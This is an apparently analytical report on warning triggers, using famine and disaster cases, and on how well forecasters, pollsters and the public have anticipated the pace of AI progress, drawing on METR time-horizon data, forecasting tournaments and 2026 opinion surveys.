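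FEWS NET, a famine warning service funded by the US government, began warning in August 2010 that a La Niña weather pattern would probably bring poor rains to Somalia. The rains at the end of the year failed. In March 2011 it warned that famine was possible if the spring rains also failed, and they did. On 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warnings, the UN declared a famine in two areas of southern Somalia.

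Oxfam and Save the Children found in *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) that donors gave large-scale funding only after the declaration. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. UN agencies have since said that roughly half of the deaths came before the declaration.

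Donors learned little from the declaration that was not already in the forecasts. It changed what they did because it was public, official and unmistakable. Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work the same way. Grace is also right that people build fire alarms, but the designers of this one set it to go off after large numbers of people were already dying.

Donors' hesitation was only one cause of the delay in aid before Somalia's 2011 famine. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned several aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism laws made others afraid to work there. But officials also had a reason to wait. Rob Bailey argued in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013) that they expect blame for spending money on a crisis that never arrives and get little credit for preventing a famine. When drought returned in 2017, donors paid much sooner and the UN declared no famine in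 Somalia. Better access and the memory of 2011 probably both helped, though famine might not have occurred even without the aid.

### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

A pre-agreed trigger is a measurable condition that commits an organisation in advance to a stated action. Aid agencies have increasingly used such triggers since the mid-2010s, in an approach called "anticipatory action". They choose a forecast and a threshold, write a plan and set money aside. When the forecast crosses the threshold, they carry out the plan without a new appeal to donors.

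In July 2020, a ten-day river forecast in Bangladesh set off preparations, and a five-day forecast then released $5.2 million from a UN emergency fund. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 poor households, mostly before the flood peaked. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money, largely because of problems with their mobile accounts. The households that received it were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

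Households weren't assigned at random, and those that missed out received nothing from the scheme. The study therefore shows that the money helped, but doesn't separate the benefit of early payment from the benefit of the money itself. Clemens Gros and colleagues (2019) found better diets and less high-interest borrowing when they evaluated cash payments made before the 2017 floods in Bangladesh, but their study has the same limitation. The International Rescue Committee addressed this problem with a randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria, which gave some households cash before expected floods and others the same amount afterwards. Those paid early took more precautions. This is direct evidence for acting early, but it comes from one flood season.

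Triggers agreed in advance make it socially and practically easier to act on a warning. Grace observes that somebody who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and neither does the official who later follows it. An agreed plan also saves the time donors would otherwise spend arguing over who pays. When the same drought hit Ethiopia and Somalia in 2011, Ethiopia's government had already agreed on a reserve fund with donors. The fund was supporting 9.6 million people within about two months of the decision to use it. But this decision was not automatic, and it came only in late summer, after the famine declaration in Somalia.

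For an exponential trend, the right threshold depends on the doubling time. With a response time of R months, a doubling time of T months and serious trouble at level C, the response has to start by the time the quantity reaches

C × 2^(−R/T).

With the earlier figures of 80% for C and 24 months for R, the threshold is about 7.4% if the quantity doubles every 7 months, 1.25% if it doubles every 4 months and 0.3% if it doubles every 3 months. Suppose planners expect a 4-month doubling time and set the trigger at 1.25%. If the quantity then starts doubling every 3 months, they will have only 18 months for a response that takes 24. They could instead agree to act when the projected time to C falls below 24 months. That rule adapts to faster growth, but it requires an estimate of the doubling time, and the estimate is least reliable while the quantity is small.

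### How triggers fail

A trigger can measure the wrong thing. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The harvest failed, and the government estimated that about 6.5 million people needed help. The insurer's model estimated about 20,000, so no payment was due. The model assumed a slower-growing type of maize than many farmers had planted, according to ActionAid's *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017). The insurer corrected the model and paid $8.1 million, months after people needed the money.

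The designers can also set the conditions too strictly. In 2017 the World Bank sold "pandemic bonds", whose buyers would forfeit money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules also required 20 deaths in a second country. For COVID-19 the rules required a wait of 12 weeks and proof that cases were still increasing. The scheme released $196 million in April 2020, when the world already had more than two million confirmed cases. The strict conditions protected investors from losing money to false alarms, which is a legitimate concern, but they delayed payment past the period when a little money could have helped most.

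Data may be missing where the danger is greatest. In 2021 a committee of famine experts could not determine whether Ethiopia's Tigray region was in famine, because the war had kept researchers out. A government that dislikes the consequences of a trigger has a reason to let the data go missing.

Even with good data and a sensible threshold, people can cancel a trigger once it causes them losses. In 1997 the US Congress adopted a formula that cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, whenever spending exceeded a target. Congress let one cut take effect, in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times and abolished it in 2015. The Bangladeshi scheme was easier to keep to because it gave people money already set aside, while the Medicare formula took money from a group that could lobby against it. The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies are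 closer to the Medicare formula, since the company they would restrict can usually rewrite them.

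## How well forecasters anticipated AI progress

A pre-agreed trigger for AI needs a measurement and some idea of how fast the measured quantity will grow. Forecasters have made dated, numerical predictions about AI since at least 2021, and enough dates have passed to check many of these predictions. Most predictions about test scores were too low, but some of the best-known predictions about AI's broader progress were too high.

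### METR's time horizon

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. To make the chart, METR gives AI models software tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. Some tasks take a person a few seconds. At the other extreme, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* gives the example of writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, which took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

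For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance that the model completes it:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the formula gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore fail at some tasks that take a person less than two hours and succeed at some that take longer. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many readers took the chart as proof that AI would replace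 most workers within five years.

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with more tasks and estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes recent growth as about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and other estimates are close to 4 months. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every 7 months, 8-fold if it doubles every 4 months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

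Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a time horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and using those limits instead of 12 hours gives doubling times of 4.8 and 2.1 months.

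The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next leading model, at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, and treated any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. As models solve more of the tasks, choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

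Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too short by the same proportion, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The errors would distort the trend only if they varied with task length, for instance because METR hired better programmers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

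A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes was within this easy range. The faster rise since then was not, so the easy range can't explain the recent acceleration.

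In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these rapidly improving capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Some are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models do worse when a task requires judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

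### Forecasts of test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised one of the first forecasting contests on AI in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four tests over the next four years. He compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

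| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected AI to reach about 50% on MATH in 2025, three years later than it did. AI did slightly worse than they expected on the altered images. Steinhardt repeated the exercise and concluded in 2023 that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had been well calibrated in the second round, while Hypermind's forecasters were still overconfident. Forecasters can evidently learn from a surprise, at least for a test whose scores have already started to rise.

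The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was much larger. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of these had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did on them. The table shows the probability they gave to the results AI later achieved.

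| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One in five events forecast at 20% should happen, so one such event doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. These four outcomes also had a common cause, and a forecaster who underestimated the overall pace of language models would have been too low on all of them, so they count for less than four independent mistakes. Still, 2.3% is a very low probability for something that happened within three years.

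The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million (experts) or 0.32 million (superforecasters) tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The participants therefore underestimated some technologies and overestimated others, much as energy forecasters did with solar and nuclear power.

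Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Accuracy had no clear relationship to participants' beliefs about long-term dangers, including AI, so the tournament's results don't show whether the worried or the unworried participants judge those dangers better.

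### Fifteen programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, company leaders, superforecasters and others through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

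The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is a difference of three problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the experts' 14% corresponds to two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast was too low, but this one result can't show by how much. The experts also disagreed with one another, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

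### Forecasts from a trend line

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used a simple trend rule to predict how AI's own forecasting skill would improve. It extrapolated scores on ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and people predict the same events, and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

That forecast has held up well so far. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster himself, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would overtake the best forecasters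 in 2026 or 2027.

In a separate contest on Metaculus in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points per question, which is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals beat every individual AI system, so this evidence does not yet show that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters.

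Trend lines can also be too low. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers measured the time horizons of models working without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, was above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

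People who follow AI professionally were surprised again in November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on its main index of test scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

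METR's best guess is that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. METR's range for the overall speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and its low end matches the top of Greenblatt's. Employees' impressions are a poor guide to the pace. Those who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast.

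### AI 2027 and Metaculus

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Its predictions were unusually specific, and readers soon began to check them. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's post noted that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% by then on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so AI had made roughly half of the predicted gain. The scenario also projected that the 80% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete 80% of the time, would reach four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

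In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and concluded that events were unfolding at roughly 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. The scenario put the first AI that codes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, that AI would arrive 31 to 35 months after publication, between November 2027 and March 2028. The team had considered 2027 a likely year, but not its central forecast. The middle of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's range was about 2028, and others on the team expected later dates.

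This error is smaller than the errors in the test-score forecasts. At 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, events take about a third to a half longer than forecast. On MATH, Hypermind's forecasters expected a rise in scores to take four years, and it took less than one. But in a scenario where each step speeds up the next, a delay of a few months in 2025 could quickly grow.

So far it seems to have shrunk instead. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, but in November 2026 it moved them earlier in response to METR's report, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi thinks the speed-up inside Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also thinks some people overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. If these forecasters change their dates by years because of a single report, their earlier dates were less certain than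 they looked.

Metaculus's forecasters have also pushed back their predicted date for the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system has to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on school mathematics and on ambiguous sentences, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In early 2022 the median forecast was in the 2030s or later. It moved much earlier as language models improved, then later again between 2025 and 2026. As of late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028.

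Nobody can score this forecast yet because the question is still open. The later date shows that forecasters came to think their 2025 estimate was too early. AI progress didn't necessarily fall short of their expectations, because the definition requires one system to do several unrelated things, including playing a 1984 video game, which AI companies have little reason to train a flagship model to do.

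### The comparison with early 2020

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that AI sceptics were repeating the mistake people made in early 2020, when they dismissed COVID-19 as a small problem while cases were doubling. He thought sceptics saw AI make mistakes and concluded that it would never do human work, or found two successive chatbots equally good in conversation and concluded that progress had stopped. He extended METR's trend to predict that AI would be able to work on its own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026.

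An epidemic is easier to predict than a technology, which weakens the comparison. AI improves because companies spend more on it and researchers find new methods, and both can stop. Schrittwieser also works for a company that benefits when people believe the trend will continue. But his prediction was specific enough to test, and it came true early on METR's chart, where Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February.

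In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They offered the S-curve only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, since early data fit both.

Part of Ge and colleagues' result comes from how they measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the total squared error, while a 100% miss on a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

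Later results rule out this logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's time horizons at the time were 1 hour 32 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes for one from July, so the ceiling would have to be about three and a half hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5 then rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three hours when METR adopted a new set of tasks. Raising the ceiling in proportion gives about five hours, which is at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or more, far above that ceiling.

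Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base AI model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that companies began training AI models to do in 2024. The base curve has its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so only AI models from the second half of 2026 can test it.

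The first results count against the slowdown that Ge and colleagues predicted. METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in November, and Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning are more direct evidence against the prediction, because they measure something close to what Ge and colleagues call the base model, which by their account should have been levelling off for almost two years. However, Astra may have gained some of that ability from its reasoning training, and five months is too short to rule out a slowdown.

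They still prove the more general point that several S-curves multiplied together can look like steady exponential growth as long as new ones keep starting. Anyone who extends METR's trend line is therefore assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning. They have so far, but no one can tell from the line when they will stop. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason, because training on reasoning will by then take up a large share of computing budgets and can't keep expanding as fast.

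### Benchmarks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks differ from most jobs because a computer can check the answers, they don't involve working with anyone else, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles. In 2025 Marcus mocked a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take a person over an hour.

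OpenAI's records of its own research allow a rough check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Marcus was right about the 12 months. Schrittwieser's prediction, which came true on METR's chart, also fails on this measure, because even in October the agents completed only about a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

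The technology writer Ramez Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and *AI 2027* badly overstate what AI can do at work, and by a growing margin. He finds that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied.

The results are different at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks in October than on 2–4 hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Their October success rate on 2–4 hour tasks, 46%, is close to GPT-5's on METR's three-hour tasks in August 2025. By this comparison, AI at work was about 14 months behind AI on METR's chart.

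If that lag stays constant, people who extended METR's trend were wrong about the date by about a year but right about the growth. If it keeps getting longer, as Naam believes, they were wrong about the growth too. Seven months of estimates from one company aren't enough to tell which is true, particularly since success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

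Forecasters often underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming, but they overestimated progress on altered images, and the most confident trend-followers overestimated how soon AI would do real work reliably. It is harder to say whether more cautious forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at real work, because forecasting contests mostly cover things that are easy to score, and few people wrote down in 2022 how much of a researcher's day AI would be able to do in 2026.

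## What the public and officials believe about the pace of AI

Forecasting contests attract people who like making predictions, while polls also reach people who have never thought about how quickly AI is improving. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, which doesn't show whether they had anticipated its pace, but about half said it was moving faster than they had expected.

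### "Too fast"

The table compares four polls of American adults: a Pew Research Center poll reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), an early May poll (Economist/YouGov, 2026), a second poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026), and an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The last column leaves out people who were unsure or gave no answer.

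| Poll (2026) | Adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose slightly between the two YouGov polls, by less than the margin of error. The share of all respondents fell from 71% to 65%, but the first poll didn't let people say they were unsure. AP-NORC's figure is the lowest among people who gave an opinion, perhaps because it asked about AI in the United States. Someone who worries about competition from China may think American AI is developing too slowly without wanting AI in general to speed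 up.

Results for smaller groups are even less consistent. YouGov (2026) found that in early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. But in the AP-NORC poll, younger people were more concerned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they would like, which doesn't show how fast they think it is improving. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that once something like AI gets going it "progresses fast on its own", and that the speed doesn't really bother her. Someone else may think chatbots have hardly improved in two years and still want their development to slow down, because they dislike chatbots or think the law is lagging behind.

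Poll answers also depend on the options offered. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Few people object to being careful in the abstract, and the question listed no downsides to it.

Pollsters seldom ask what people think AI can do. In YouGov's second poll, 43% said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. Each answer was defensible, because AI did much better in mathematics contests than at real research.

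### Worry came early and then stayed level

In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute published a YouGov poll in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. The group campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but later polls by other organisations found similar results.

Most of these voters had little experience of the technology. Gottfried and colleagues report that only 18% of American adults said in 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT. Few could have named any harm it had done them. People can therefore worry about a technology before they know much about it or it visibly hurts anyone.

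Americans worried less, however, before the technology itself was visible. When Pew asked them in 2021 whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% were more concerned. The share was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and rose to 52% by August 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Between those last two surveys, METR's time horizon doubled about eight times, from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, but the share of concerned Americans didn't change. On another repeated question, the share who thought AI did more harm than good even fell at first, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39% in 2026 (Gallup (2026)).

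These questions measure how many people are worried, not how worried they are, so they could miss people who were mildly concerned in 2023 and are alarmed now. But the answers show no sign that the public is following the trend, and the launch of a famous product seems to have changed more minds than three years of exponential improvement did.

Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The pace of progress can't explain this threefold difference, because all three countries have access to much the same AI models.

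### "Faster than expected"

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the closest direct evidence that people failed to anticipate the pace of AI. In its phone survey of 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, 51% said AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast.

About six people found progress surprisingly fast for every one who found it surprisingly slow, so more people underestimated progress than overestimated it. Graduates were no less surprised than other people (53% and 50%). This fits the experiments in which education did little to correct exponential growth bias.

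But to answer the question, people have to remember an expectation they probably never wrote down. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. If Americans misremember their expectations about AI in the same way, some of the 38% who say that progress matched their expectations were surprised by it.

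There could also be an error in the other direction, because someone who never had an expectation may say "faster" to express unease, especially since the interviewers had just asked how concerned people were about AI. Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% against 45%) and to be very concerned (44% against 32%), which fits this explanation. But Republicans and independents were about equally likely to say "faster" (51% and 50%), although only 28% of Republicans were very concerned, compared with 42% of independents. Unease therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

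Forecasts made at the time don't rely on people's memories, and in one early survey the American public expected faster progress than AI researchers did. In 2018 researchers asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median answer was 54%. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the chance at 50% by around 2061.

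GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the report on the American survey, doubts that different definitions caused the gap, partly because a pilot survey that used the experts' definition had similar results. Americans with computer science or engineering degrees also gave earlier dates than the experts did. The experts' forecasts have since moved closer to the public's, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues gave 2047.

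This is weak evidence of foresight, because people who have no idea often answer "about 50%", which happens to be a bold forecast for a date only ten years away. Answers can be very different when a question lets people reject the premise. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey that asked a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults whether AI would have various major effects and, if so, when. Of the 1,026 who replied between June and October 2024, more than four in five expected major medical breakthroughs, but fewer than a third expected machines that could do every type of job as well as humans. Because only a quarter of those invited replied, the results may overrepresent people interested in AI.

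The forecasts Americans made in 2018 are hard to reconcile with the surprise Americans reported in 2026, unless most people never had a settled expectation. In that case, people who answered "faster than expected" meant something closer to "I hadn't thought about it".

### The public and specialists

If ordinary people underestimate AI because they don't follow it, specialists should expect larger effects than the public does. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Both groups were surveyed in 2024 about what they expected over the next 20 years.

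Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of the experts. The experts were also much more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States (56%, compared with 17% of the public).

Truck drivers were an exception. 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of trucking jobs, but only 33% of the public did. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers. Perhaps people judge by what they have already seen. Most American supermarkets have self-checkout machines, but few people in 2024 had seen a driverless truck. However, this doesn't explain why the public was more pessimistic than the experts about teachers and doctors.

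The experts' answers aren't a reliable standard for judging the public's, because the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI too. Pew's expert sample also included only those who chose to reply, and many of them earn their living from AI.

A smaller study, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), found a similar gap in attitudes. It surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI, most of them in Europe, in 2025. Among the public, 83% said AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. When asked about the future, 77% of the public and 51% of the practitioners gave negative answers.

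Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, and 30% of the respondents they counted as the public worked in technology. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about Europeans in general, but the gap still suggests that the people building AI are not uniformly confident about how it will develop.

### Officials

Officials' beliefs matter more for early action than those of most voters, but there is much less evidence about what officials believe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two survey waves, one before ChatGPT's launch, in 2022, and one after, in 2023.

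Local officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Democratic officials supported regulation more strongly than Republicans in both survey waves, and a majority of Republicans supported it only in the second. Public concern jumped over the same period, and both changes came when AI became famous. Two waves aren't enough to establish that ChatGPT caused the shift among officials, since much else about AI was in the news by 2023.

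The survey measured what officials expected AI to do and which policies they favoured. For this report, it would be more useful to know when they expected AI to reach a particular level and whether they knew how fast it was improving. An official who expects mass unemployment in 2050 and one who expects it in 2028 can give the same answer to a question about risks, but only the one who expects it in 2028 has a reason to start a programme that takes two years to build.

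### Telling people when AI will arrive

People who underestimate the pace of AI might support earlier action if they were told when to expect human-level AI. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Participants read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no date, according to ScienceBlog.

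UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that forecasts that human-level AI would arrive sooner made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. The forecasts didn't meaningfully change when people expected job losses to happen, or their support for retraining workers or a universal basic income. Oddly, the most distant forecast, 2060, raised worry about job losses in the nearer future. ScienceBlog discusses this as a problem of credibility. In March 2024, readers may have dismissed a forecast of human-level AI within two years and taken a cautious one more seriously.

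The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but not one of 3 or 4. Still, a forecast of 2026 is so much earlier than one of 2060 that one might have expected a large change in opinion.

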